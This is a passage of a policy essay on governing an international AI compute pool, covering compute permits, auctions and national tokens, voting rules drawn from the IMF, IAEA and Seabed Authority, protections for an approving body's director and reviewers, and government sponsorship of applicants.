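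A lottery for compute would have the same weakness. If C won 20 units, it could sell them to B for $40, and an applicant with no workload could do the same. The body could keep most speculators out by admitting only applicants with a permitted workload. It could also forbid resale, but then a winner whose project failed would have no reason to give up its time early enough for someone else to use it. A better rule might let winners return unused time for a refund and have the body sell it again.

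The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates satellites' orbits and radio frequencies. For most frequencies, it gives priority to whoever files first. This favours countries that can already build satellites and encourages operators to file for satellites they may never launch. For some other frequencies, the ITU's member states have agreed on plans that set aside an orbital position for each country, including those with no satellite.

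Kenya would clearly do better under a plan than in a race to file first. But a planned share can lie unused for years, which is more wasteful with chips than with orbits. An empty orbital position can still be used next year, but an idle hour of chip time is lost and the chip soon becomes outdated. A pool could set aside capacity for each country, auction whatever the country had not claimed by a certain date, and pay the country the proceeds.

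### Proposals for tradable compute permits

Regulators rarely use tradable permits outside environmental and natural-resources law. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach 2023) lists a few exceptions, including taxi licences and airport landing slots, and finds that governments have adopted few, if any, of the other proposals for such permits. Several writers have still proposed permits for compute, with quite different aims.

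Christoph would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold permits for what they use. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for the number of permits each developer needs. A developer with strong safeguards might need permits for only half its compute, while a careless one might need permits for twice its compute. Regulators would enforce the system through random audits and rising penalties, and auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

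The multiplier gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but it makes the cap less strict than it looks. Suppose regulators issue permits for 10²⁶ FLOP and every run uses 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers could carry out twenty runs with a multiplier of 0.5, but only five with a multiplier of 2. Generous evaluators could therefore allow four times as much total compute under the same cap. A careless developer with enough money could also buy the extra permits and proceed. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and sees permits as only one part of a larger system. He also warns that developers may split their workloads to stay below the thresholds.

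Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable permits for inference only, to make AI more efficient and help smaller companies. A regulator would give companies free "AI Allowances" for electricity, based on how much computing they do and a benchmark for the energy it should take. For example, two companies that do the same amount of work might receive 100 allowances each. The more efficient one needs 80 and sells 20 to the other, which needs 120. Companies could also save allowances for later years.

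In the mathematical model behind the proposal, a company that performs x operations loses x⁻ᵏ because its models are imperfect and pays a running cost of a per operation. Its best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If permits trade at a price b per operation, this becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a permit price equal to the running cost, the company would do about 29 per cent less computing. The number of free permits it receives does not appear in the formula. A company with more permits than it needs gives up the sale price of each one it uses, so it uses the same amount of compute as a company that has to buy permits. This is why A and B used the same amounts under grandfathering as under the auction.

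The model assumes an allowance price instead of deriving one. If regulators issued too many allowances, as the EU did, the price would fall towards zero and the saving would disappear. That could easily happen here, because companies that do more inference qualify for more allowances. The scheme may well reward efficient data centres, but it does not firmly limit how much AI they run.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes the most ambitious scheme, in a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and limit the production of chips and robots. They auction production permits, which companies can trade freely, and the public receives the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, production may still grow fourfold a year, and by 2032 the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents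 and pays a dividend of $45,000.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares this to a tax on chips and robots combined with a basic income. The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to pay before they built anything. But ownership would remain concentrated, since the public would receive money and no control over the chips. The permits would also cover only building chips, so somebody would still have to decide what may run on them.

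Any of these markets would need a reliable price, and there is no good one yet. In August 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked for comments on financial contracts tied to the cost of compute. It noted that buyers and sellers mostly agree on prices privately, and that compute may not yet be standardised enough for such contracts, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*. Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comments on compute derivatives amid growing AI demand* reports that the commission also asked about the risk of manipulation. Some private renters have signed contracts for chips and then lost the chips to a higher bidder, according to Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*. A public pool would have to guarantee that a winning bidder, such as a hospital, kept the time it had won.

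### Rich bidders and poor ones

Purchasing power matters even more when the bidders come from different countries. An American company can outbid a Kenyan hospital because it has more money, even if the hospital's work is more valuable. The body could instead give each member state tokens that only work in the pool's auctions.

Suppose that A, B and C come from different countries, each with 100 tokens, and that each bids as much as it can afford for all the units it wants. C can offer 5 tokens a unit, B 2 and A about 1.4, so C would get its 20 units, B 50 and A only 30. This outcome is very different from the earlier one, although the applicants want the same things.

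It would be hard to persuade Washington or Beijing to accept the same number of tokens for every country, since Luxembourg would get as many as China. Tokens in proportion to population would favour China and India, and tokens in proportion to existing chips would favour the United States. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts a similar dispute over robots, in which the United States would object to a cap based on how many each country already has, because China has more. With chips, Washington would probably support allocation based on existing stocks.

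The body would also have to decide whether states could sell their tokens for cash. Kenya's government might earn more by selling its tokens to an American company than its hospitals could pay for them, and might spend the money on something more useful than a lung model. But it might also waste the money, and Kenyan researchers would still have no chips. If the pool's purpose is to help poorer countries build their own AI, the body should probably bar states from selling at least part of their share.

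Officials would also have to check that applicants used reserved compute for its stated purpose. Companies do not routinely publish how they use their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the figures. Lifland wants these reports to help slow AI development, but a pool could use similar ones to detect whether a public-health group was supplying laboratory B with cheap compute.

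### Why permission must come before price

Trading works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it, but the danger from training compute depends partly on how much is used in a single run. Suppose ten developers each hold permits for 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in a single run. If one of them bought all the permits, it could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The total compute would be the same, but the model could be far more dangerous than any of the ten smaller ones. A developer that saved ten years of permits could do this without buying any. A cap on total compute therefore cannot replace a limit on each run, and a permit to use compute should never count as permission for a particular workload.

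The body should also finish reviewing workloads before it sells any compute time. If it held the auction first and then refused A's workload, 70 units would be left over, and B would have been turned away for no reason. The reviewers would also know that A had already paid $140, and they might find it easier to approve a doubtful run than to cancel the largest sale of the year.

Even with the right order, the decision on A would affect what everyone else pays. Without A, the remaining applicants want only 70 of the 100 units, so the price would fall to zero or to whatever minimum the body set. B would get everything it wanted for almost nothing, so its government would have a strong incentive to find fault with A's safety case. The body would have the opposite incentive, because refusing A could cost it the whole $200. Auction revenue therefore should not pay the reviewers' salaries. Member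 states could fund them separately and spend the revenue on something else.

Resale would need the same separation. A buyer should need its own permission before using the time, or A could sell ten units to a company whose workload nobody had reviewed. If reviewers stopped A's run halfway because a test had revealed a dangerous ability, the body should probably refund the unused units so that A wouldn't lose the money by reporting the result honestly.

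## Whose votes should count, and who should lead the body?

A council would have to adopt the rules on permission and allocation, and governments would first have to agree on how to divide its votes. They could give every state one vote, weight votes by financial contribution, or reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI. International organisations have tried all of these. Governments have also fought over who runs the staff, because a government that can get a director dismissed may have more influence over the reviewers than its votes suggest.

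### One vote for each state

Each member state has one vote on the council of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some much larger organisations use the same rule. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, gives every member one vote in its Assembly and requires a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions, according to IMOA's *Section 4. The Authority*.

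Equal votes would give Kenya as much say as the United States. In a worldwide body with the ITU's 194 member states, the 98 smallest could form a majority, though they have less than a tenth of the world's population and few of its AI chips. If they voted to give themselves most of a compute pool, the states that had supplied the chips would probably leave.

Founders of international organisations have usually given every state a vote in a large assembly but given most of the power to a small council, so the serious disputes are about the council. The Seabed Authority's Assembly needs the Council's recommendation to decide any matter that also falls to the Council, and must send the matter back if it disagrees. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the General Conference of all members can approve the budget or return it with comments, but cannot write its own.

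### Votes in proportion to money

A country's votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, depend mainly on its quota, the amount it pays in. In April 2017 the United States had 16.53 per cent of the votes, Japan 6.16 and China 6.09, according to the IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). The United States had about 300 times as many votes as Armenia, which shared a director on the executive board with Belgium, Israel and other countries.

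At the IMF, a simple majority can approve a loan, but major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent of the vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The 85 per cent rule gives the United States a veto, because all the other members together held only 83.47 per cent in 2017. China and Japan could not have blocked a decision even by voting together.

Changes to IMF quotas need an 85 per cent majority, and the IMF cannot change a member's quota without that member's consent. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) expected that members might not agree on new quotas because of the US position. A rule like this would cause more trouble for a compute pool, because a country's share of the world's chips can change a great deal in two or three years.

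A member's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to its power. Suppose a pool has four members, P, Q, R and S, with 75, 15, 5 and 5 votes. If decisions need a simple majority, P makes all of them alone and the other three have no power, although they hold a quarter of the votes.

Now suppose that a decision needs 80 votes. P can reach 80 with any one of the others, but they cannot pass anything without P. Seven combinations of members can win:

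PQ, PR, PS, PQR, PQS, PRS and PQRS.

The Banzhaf index, a common measure of voting power, counts how often each member is critical, meaning that a winning combination would lose without it. P is critical in all seven winning combinations. Q is critical only in PQ, because in the larger combinations P and another member can reach 80 without Q. R is likewise critical only in PR, and S only in PS. P therefore has 70 per cent of the ten critical positions, and the others have 10 per cent each. By this measure, Q has the same power as R despite having three times as many votes.

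| Votes needed | P (75 votes) | Q (15 votes) | R (5 votes) | S (5 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 85 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 90 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

At 85, P needs either Q or both of the small members, so Q's power triples. At 90, P and Q must both agree, and they need nobody else. R and S would then pay a tenth of the costs and have no influence on any vote. A small country that negotiated hard for an extra vote or two but ignored the size of the required majority could easily end up in this position.

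The index treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic if Q and P are rivals who never vote together. It also doesn't account for bargaining, though P might get its way by offering R more chips or threatening to stop paying. But it is a useful check on any plan that allocates votes by investment, such as Forethought's, which would put the United States in the same position as P at 51.

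### Seats for the most advanced states

If states elect the whole council with equal votes, they may leave out a powerful country. In November 2026, the ITU's members elected a 48-seat council for the next four years. It includes Kenya but not Russia, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The United States and China would be unlikely to hand their chips to a body that might exclude them from its council.

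The IAEA reserves seats for such states on its Board of Governors. The Board closely parallels a compute council because the agency's founders also planned to pool a resource, nuclear material. Under the IAEA statute, members can hand over nuclear material and the Board decides how to use it. No member can reserve its contribution for a particular project. Before approving a project, the Board must consider whether the work is useful and technically feasible. The agency must also avoid storing large amounts of nuclear material in any one country or region, a rule that a compute pool could copy.

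The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board chooses the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight regions has no state among the ten, the Board also chooses the most advanced state in that region. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and they cannot immediately run for the same kind of seat again. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. An advanced state therefore has a more or less permanent seat but no veto or extra votes.

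Governments have argued about these seats for seventy years. According to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), India warned in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a colonial situation in the atomic age. Egypt argued that a country claiming to be advanced should have to prove it. By the late 1960s the United States itself spoke of "11 de facto permanent members".

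African countries did particularly badly at first. The negotiators had informally promised Africa and the Middle East a second elected seat, but did not put it in the statute. In 1957 the General Conference elected Egypt to the first seat and rejected Morocco for the second. The Board's seat for the most advanced state in the region went to South Africa, then under apartheid. An amendment to the statute that came into force in 1963 guaranteed the region three elected seats. Countries that join a compute pool because they were promised a seat should get the promise written into the treaty.

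In 1988 a working group examined six ways of dividing the Board's seats between regions. All six have a rough equivalent for compute.

| Basis the IAEA group examined | Equivalent for a compute pool | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of member states | The same | Africa |
| Population | The same | India and China |
| Nuclear power development | AI chips in use | The United States and China |
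| Nuclear research capability | AI research | The United States and China |
| Production of source material | Chip manufacturing | Taiwan and South Korea |
| Financial contribution | Money paid into the pool | Rich countries |

The group concluded that no single factor could produce an ideal Board. A later group of experts combined several factors and mostly agreed on which to use, but not on how much weight to give each. In 1999 the General Conference adopted an amendment to enlarge the Board, but it was still not in force in September 2026 because two thirds of the member states must ratify it first.

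A compute council could not wait that long. Its founders could write a formula into the treaty and have the staff recalculate the seats every two years from audited figures. This would also take the decision away from the outgoing council, whose members have an interest in judging that they still count as advanced.

The formula would not help Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but is not a UN member. At the IAEA, a member state outside the eight regions cannot sit on the Board, and the Arab states long resisted any change that would place Israel in their region. China would presumably resist a seat for Taiwan just as firmly.

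### How the Seabed Authority decides

The Seabed Authority goes further than the IAEA by building competing interests into its voting rules. Under the 1994 agreement that the UN General Assembly adopted, its Council has 36 members. Four come from the large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four from the largest investors in seabed mining, and four from the large exporters of the same minerals. Another six are developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states, and the last 18 seats provide geographical balance.

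The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries among the remaining 24 members form a fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, a decision needs a two-thirds majority and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

The Council decides on applications differently. A company that wants to explore part of the seabed submits a plan of work, which goes first to experts on the Legal and Technical Commission. If a majority of the commission recommends the plan, the Council has to approve it unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. With all 36 voting, opponents need 24 votes and at least three of the four in each small chamber, so two investors could save a plan that the other 34 members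 wanted to reject.

If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. But if the commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the plan passes only if the Council approves it under the ordinary rules, so its supporters would need the 24 votes. A simple majority of the commission therefore decides whether a plan's supporters or its opponents have the harder task.

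The hospital in Nairobi would do well under this system. Once the reviewers had recommended its lung model, a hostile government would have to persuade two thirds of the council to block it. If the council was busy or deadlocked, the hospital could start after two months.

The same rule would be reckless for the largest training runs. The states with the biggest AI developers would take the place of the investors' chamber, and two of them could protect a run that everybody else considered dangerous. There would also be less time to correct a mistake than with a seabed mine, which takes years to develop. For runs above a certain size, a compute council should probably refuse a run unless a special majority approves it.

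The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when a vote fails. In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's authorities must approve mid-sized training runs, so anyone who can veto their decision can stop a run. In the Seabed Authority's procedure for recommended plans, two investors can block a rejection, which helps the applicant. The US veto at the IMF protects the existing quotas.

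If a council needs vetoes, it would be safer to give them to groups of governments rather than single governments. A government that wanted to block a rival's application out of spite would need partners, and some of them might ask for a better reason before agreeing. Belgium defended this kind of group veto in 1985, when it argued that no reform of the IAEA Board could succeed unless the reform kept the "blocking third", the share of votes needed to stop a two-thirds decision.

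States can also have a lot of influence through the budget. The Seabed Authority's Council and Assembly must base financial decisions on the advice of a 15-member Finance Committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. Until the authority can cover its costs without members' assessed contributions, the five largest contributors are guaranteed seats on the committee. Each of them can therefore hold up a budget recommendation, even though it has only one vote in the Assembly.

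### Seats for firms, scientists and users

Companies would know more about training runs than most governments on the council. The ITU has more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026), but only member states elect its leaders.

Giving companies a vote would be hard to defend, because a laboratory on the council would vote on its competitors' applications and see their plans. Companies would still have some influence without seats, because governments listen to them. The Seabed Authority counts investments by a state's companies when it decides which states qualify as investors. It seems better to let all developers comment publicly on draft rules but keep them out of individual cases.

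Scientists could have a stronger role. The ITU's members elect twelve people to its Radio Regulations Board, an independent body that approves the procedures for applying the treaty on radio frequencies. Regional quotas ensure they come from all over the world, and the board elected in November includes members from Botswana, Kazakhstan and the United States. An approving body could elect a technical commission in the same way and give its recommendations as much weight as the Seabed Authority gives those of its own commission. Governments might still nominate loyal officials, so it would help if scientific academies drew up the list of candidates.

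Users such as hospitals and small companies would be most useful in deciding how to allocate compute. They know what happens to a project that receives a third of the chips it needs, which a diplomat may not. They have no special knowledge of whether somebody else's model is dangerous, so there is little reason to give them a vote on which workloads to permit.

### The removal of José Bustani

Even a well-designed council depends on its staff for information, and the staff report to a director. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites to check that states obey the ban on chemical weapons. Its member states reappointed its first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil, by acclamation in May 2000, a year before his first term ended. His second term was due to run until May 2005.

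In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, set out to remove Bustani. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002), it accused him of financial mismanagement and of trying to dismiss his deputy. The organisation could afford only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed chronic underfunding and said Washington had imposed an inadequate budget.

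Another dispute was over Bustani's wish to send chemical weapons inspectors to Baghdad, which might have weakened the American case for war. The Sun Journal reported that a former deputy to John Bolton, then a US undersecretary of state, later said Bolton thought Bustani "had to go" particularly for this reason.

The United States first proposed a no-confidence motion in the OPCW's Executive Council on 21 March. The motion received 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed the support of two thirds of all council members. Washington then called a special session of the full membership. OPCW (2002) reports that 113 states registered for it. On 22 April, members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss Bustani, with 43 abstentions.

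The motion needed two thirds of the states that voted for or against, and it won 87 per cent of them. But the 48 states in favour were slightly fewer than half of the 98 that took part, and only about a third of all members. Brazil, China and Russia were among the seven that voted against. Many governments may have abstained because they disliked the motion but did not want to oppose Washington openly. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed, and people speculated that this had influenced the vote.

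Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003), holding that dismissing an international civil servant before their term ends is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political.

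The judges set aside Bustani's dismissal. They found the member states' only stated reason, a "lack of confidence" in him, extremely vague. They wrote that heads of international organisations have fixed terms partly to protect their independence, and that this protection would be worthless if members could dismiss them at will. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the person's defence.

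The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay until May 2005, minus what he had received on leaving, along with €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, but he had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he promised to return to the OPCW for technical assistance to developing countries.

The legal victory probably did little to protect his successors. The OPCW had to pay the award, so the United States bore only its usual share of the cost, and it had got the change it wanted fifteen months earlier. The legal commentary *Casenote* points out that, on one reading, the judgment took the law in a new direction by overturning a decision of an organisation's full membership, but a government might still think that removing an inconvenient director was worth three years' salary.

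### Elections at WIPO and the ITU

Governments more often fight over appointments than dismissals. In 2020 a Chinese candidate, Wang Binying, sought to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. The United States campaigned against her, and Daren Tang of Singapore won.

Two years later an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ran against a Russian, Rashid Ismailov, to lead the ITU. She won with 139 votes, according to CircleID's *ITU Secretary-General Elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2022). On 12 November 2026 the members re-elected her with 164 of 173 votes. She had no opponent this time, as Infobae's *La estadounidense Bogdan-Martin, reelegida al frente de la UIT* (2026) noted, so the larger number is little evidence of her popularity. The election of her deputy was closer. None of the three candidates won a majority in either of two ballots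 that day, and Adel Darwish of Bahrain won later in the conference.

Repeated ballots are slow, but they force candidates to win votes beyond their initial supporters. This would be valuable in an approving body, where a director elected with 35 per cent of the votes might owe the job to one superpower's allies.

The ITU also limits how much power the winner of an election gains. CircleID describes it as four largely autonomous bodies, of which the secretary-general runs only one. The member states elect the heads of the technical sectors separately. A compute pool could similarly put one person in charge of permission and another in charge of allocation, and elect them in different years. Governments might still trade support for the two posts, but no single election would give a country's candidate control over both. The post of director in the agreement by Scher and colleagues would be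 much more valuable to win, because the director could change the limits on training runs in an emergency.

### Rules that would protect the reviewers

A ban on political instructions is necessary but weak. IAEA staff may not take instructions from governments, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The OPCW had a similar ban when its members removed its director-general, José Bustani. An approving body would also need rules for appointing and removing its director.

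A director who hopes for a second term has a reason to avoid offending large states, especially in the final year of the first. A single term of about seven years would remove this incentive. The council could choose the director by a two-thirds vote, and the full membership could then confirm the choice, much as the IAEA's General Conference approves the director whom its Board appoints. If the members could not agree before a term ended, the outgoing director could stay for a few months so that nobody gained from leaving the post empty.

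Dismissing the director should require written charges and a hearing before independent judges. If the judges found serious misconduct, the members could vote to dismiss by a two-thirds majority of all members, not just of those voting for or against. The 48 votes against Bustani would have fallen far short of this threshold. The director's contract should also name the tribunal that can hear a complaint. UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, added such a clause in 1999. The OPCW had no such clause, so it could argue that Bustani's case should not be heard at all.

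Strong protection against dismissal means a bad director could approve dangerous workloads while the hearing went on. To reduce this risk, the council could suspend the director's emergency powers immediately and leave the director's other duties unchanged until the judges had decided. It should not be able to suspend the director altogether, because governments would then use suspension as a quick dismissal.

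The body also needs funding rules. If one state pays a fifth of the budget, its threat to stop paying can be as effective as a veto. Members could pay two years in advance, and the body could keep enough in reserve to continue its reviews for a year without its largest contributor. A state that fell behind on its payments could lose its vote on appointments and dismissals.

Reviewers need protection from the director as well as from governments. Suppose a reviewer objects to a large American training run and the director, under pressure, gives the case to someone more agreeable. Because no member state has voted, there may be no decision to appeal. The body could assign reviewers to cases by lot and bar the director from replacing them without a written reason. It should also hire them directly on long contracts, because an official on loan from a ministry might have to return there the year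 after refusing a project the ministry supported.

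## Should applicants have to go through their own governments?

Even well-protected reviewers can judge only the applications they receive. Hubble and INCITE take applications directly from researchers. But under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the hospital in Nairobi could not apply by itself, because Kenya's government would have to submit the hospital's code and data.

If the government forwarded every application, the hospital would face little more than a delay. But a sponsoring government may also rank applications or refuse to forward them. Suppose Kenya could submit five applications a year and 30 teams wanted to apply. Ministry officials would then turn away 25 teams before any international reviewer saw their applications.

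### Why treaties ask for a sponsor

A treaty binds the states that join it, but not their companies or hospitals. If a Kenyan hospital promised to keep its model's parameters private and then published them, the approving body could exclude it from the pool, but only Kenya could fine it or prosecute its staff.

Deep-sea mining raises the same question. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs sponsorship from a member state whose nationality it has before it can get a contract from the International Seabed Authority. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. Member states that apply for themselves need no sponsor.

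The Authority's Council asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsors have to do. Eleven judges answered unanimously in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion. A sponsor must make its best efforts to ensure that its company obeys the rules, but it does not guarantee that the company will. How much it has to do depends on the risk. According to the tribunal's summary, ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), the sponsor needs laws and officials to enforce them, not just a contract with the company.

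Suppose a pool used the same rules, and the hospital's carelessness with its model caused $50 million of damage, of which the hospital could pay only $5 million. If Kenya had suitable laws and had enforced them, it would owe nothing, and the victims would lose $45 million. Kenya would be liable only if its neglect of its duties had led to the damage. The judges suggested that states could consider a trust fund for losses that nobody has to cover.

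A sponsor is therefore liable only for its own negligence. Compensation would also be little help after an AI catastrophe. The requirement that a sponsor have working laws is more useful, but the Seabed Authority can sign a contract before the sponsor has passed any. A compute pool should probably check for these laws first, although this would exclude good researchers in countries whose parliaments are slow to pass them.

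### Who never reaches the reviewers

The convention doesn't oblige any state to sponsor its own nationals. If a compute treaty copied this, a government could keep out a university whose rector had stood for the opposition, or a team that wanted to build speech recognition for a minority language the government discourages. It wouldn't have to refuse the application, because an official could just not forward it. The reviewers might approve every application they received from that country without learning that there were others.

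Rivals of a favoured company would also worry about leaks, because the ministry that handled their applications would learn how their models work. If that ministry owned part of the country's largest AI company, it could delay a rival's application and tell the company what it had learned.

The nationality rule is hardest on people who have left their country. A researcher who fled abroad would need the backing of the government they fled from, and a stateless researcher would have no government to ask. Seabed contractors must keep their sponsorship as well as obtain it, so under the same rule a new government could end a compute project by withdrawing its support.

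International teams need several governments to agree. If each government sponsors 80 per cent of the applications it receives, and they decide independently, a team that needs three sponsors will get all three only 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With five sponsors, the figure falls to 33 per cent. Governments have another reason for caution, because the ITLOS judges said that several sponsors of one company are jointly liable. A careful government may therefore have to pay for another sponsor's carelessness.

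### The Metals Company

Large companies can often choose their sponsor by choosing where to set up a subsidiary. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has one subsidiary sponsored by Nauru, an island state of about 12,000 people, and another sponsored by Tonga. The subsidiaries' contracts with the Seabed Authority date from 2011 and 2012. Each contract lets the subsidiary explore about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific for nodules containing copper, manganese and nickel, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*.

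The judges warned in 2011 about sponsors "of convenience", since companies from rich countries might set up in poorer ones to get lighter regulation. They held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same duties, which makes such a move less attractive. The rule on effective control could also help, but its effect depends on what counts as control. The parent company is Canadian, yet the subsidiaries' sponsors are Nauru and Tonga. A compute treaty would need a clear test, such as who owns more than half the shares.

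The convention also gives companies a reason to look for a poorer sponsor, because it reserves half of the proposed contract areas for the Authority and developing states. This may be a fair bargain for Nauru, which could hardly afford to mine the deep sea alone. But if a compute pool reserved chips for poorer countries, American and Chinese companies would presumably open offices there to apply for them.

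The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in April 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to make seabed mining easier under American law, including in international waters. Soon afterwards The Metals Company announced that it would pursue commercial mining through an American subsidiary, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts.

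The American subsidiary is applying under a 1980 law that allows only American citizens and companies to mine. In January 2026 the US government let companies apply for exploration and mining together, and the subsidiary did so the next day. It applied for about 65,000 square kilometres, partly overlapping areas held by the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The parent company therefore has two routes to the overlapping seabed. Nauru has to supervise the Nauruan subsidiary but has no obvious power over the American one.

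The International Seabed Authority's Council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaking their obligations. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) attributes the inquiry largely to The Metals Company's plans in the United States. Two of the company's subsidiaries sued the Authority at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July 2026 the judges issued interim orders without deciding who was right. According to the company's own *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), the orders require the Authority to tell the subsidiaries clearly what it is investigating and give them reasonable time to respond.

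The Authority nevertheless extended the Nauruan subsidiary's exploration contract that month, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026), so the company kept that contract despite its American application. It did not yet have the American mining permit. In November it expected US officials to decide by mid-December whether to certify its application, according to Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*. Certification is only a step towards the permit.

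A company could do much the same with AI chips if enough of them remained outside the pool. It could apply through a small friendly state and, if the reviewers were slow, turn to a large country with its own data centres. A pool that held nearly all advanced chips would close this second route, but it would also leave researchers with no alternative if their governments refused to sponsor them.

### Britain's access to American models

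A government may also want to examine its companies' work before a foreign reviewer does. Developers voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, test advanced models before release. In September 2026 the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cited Politico. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

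The US government's request was not a formal ban, but the companies had good reason to take it seriously because the government had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 only three months earlier. The administration had also begun to approve the lists of partners that could use the companies' most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official said the companies' participation was voluntary.

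It is unclear how much testing the request prevented. The institute did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic may have been following the government's wishes or acting for its own reasons. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

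A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before it shared the models with partners. That is reasonable, because a model that is good at finding security flaws could find them in American networks. The official also gave a much broader reason, "because they're American companies", which would justify holding back any application for as long as Washington liked.

The administration reversed its request within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He had lobbied for the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last,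 he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about that.

The institute is a reviewer, not an applicant for compute, but an approving body could easily end up in the same position. If American companies needed Washington's sponsorship, the government could delay their applications without making informal requests. Britain is a close ally with a well-funded institute, and its minister could raise the matter with the White House, but a hospital whose application was stuck in a ministry would probably have to wait.

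### Ways around an unwilling government

A compute pool may need sponsors less than the Seabed Authority does. A mining ship works far out at sea, whereas the hospital's training run would take place in a building where inspectors could stop it at once. The sponsor matters most when the hospital takes the finished model back to Kenya. If the parameters stayed at the computing centre and doctors used the model remotely, the approving body could keep control of it without the Kenyan government's help.

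The body could therefore let applicants either find a sponsor and take the model away, or apply directly and leave it at the centre. The second option would be harder for the hospital, which would need a reliable connection, permission to send patients' records abroad, and chips for inference every year. Very small jobs could go ahead without a sponsor. Even in seabed mining, companies do not need one for prospecting, the first search for minerals.

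A quota could guarantee direct applicants some capacity. Suppose a pool reserves 10 of its 100 units for them. If they request 60 units and sponsored applicants request 180, direct applicants will get a sixth of what they request and sponsored applicants will get half. A better rule would rank all applicants together and treat the 10 units as a minimum. The body would also have to stop governments from sending favoured companies through the direct route to give them a second chance.

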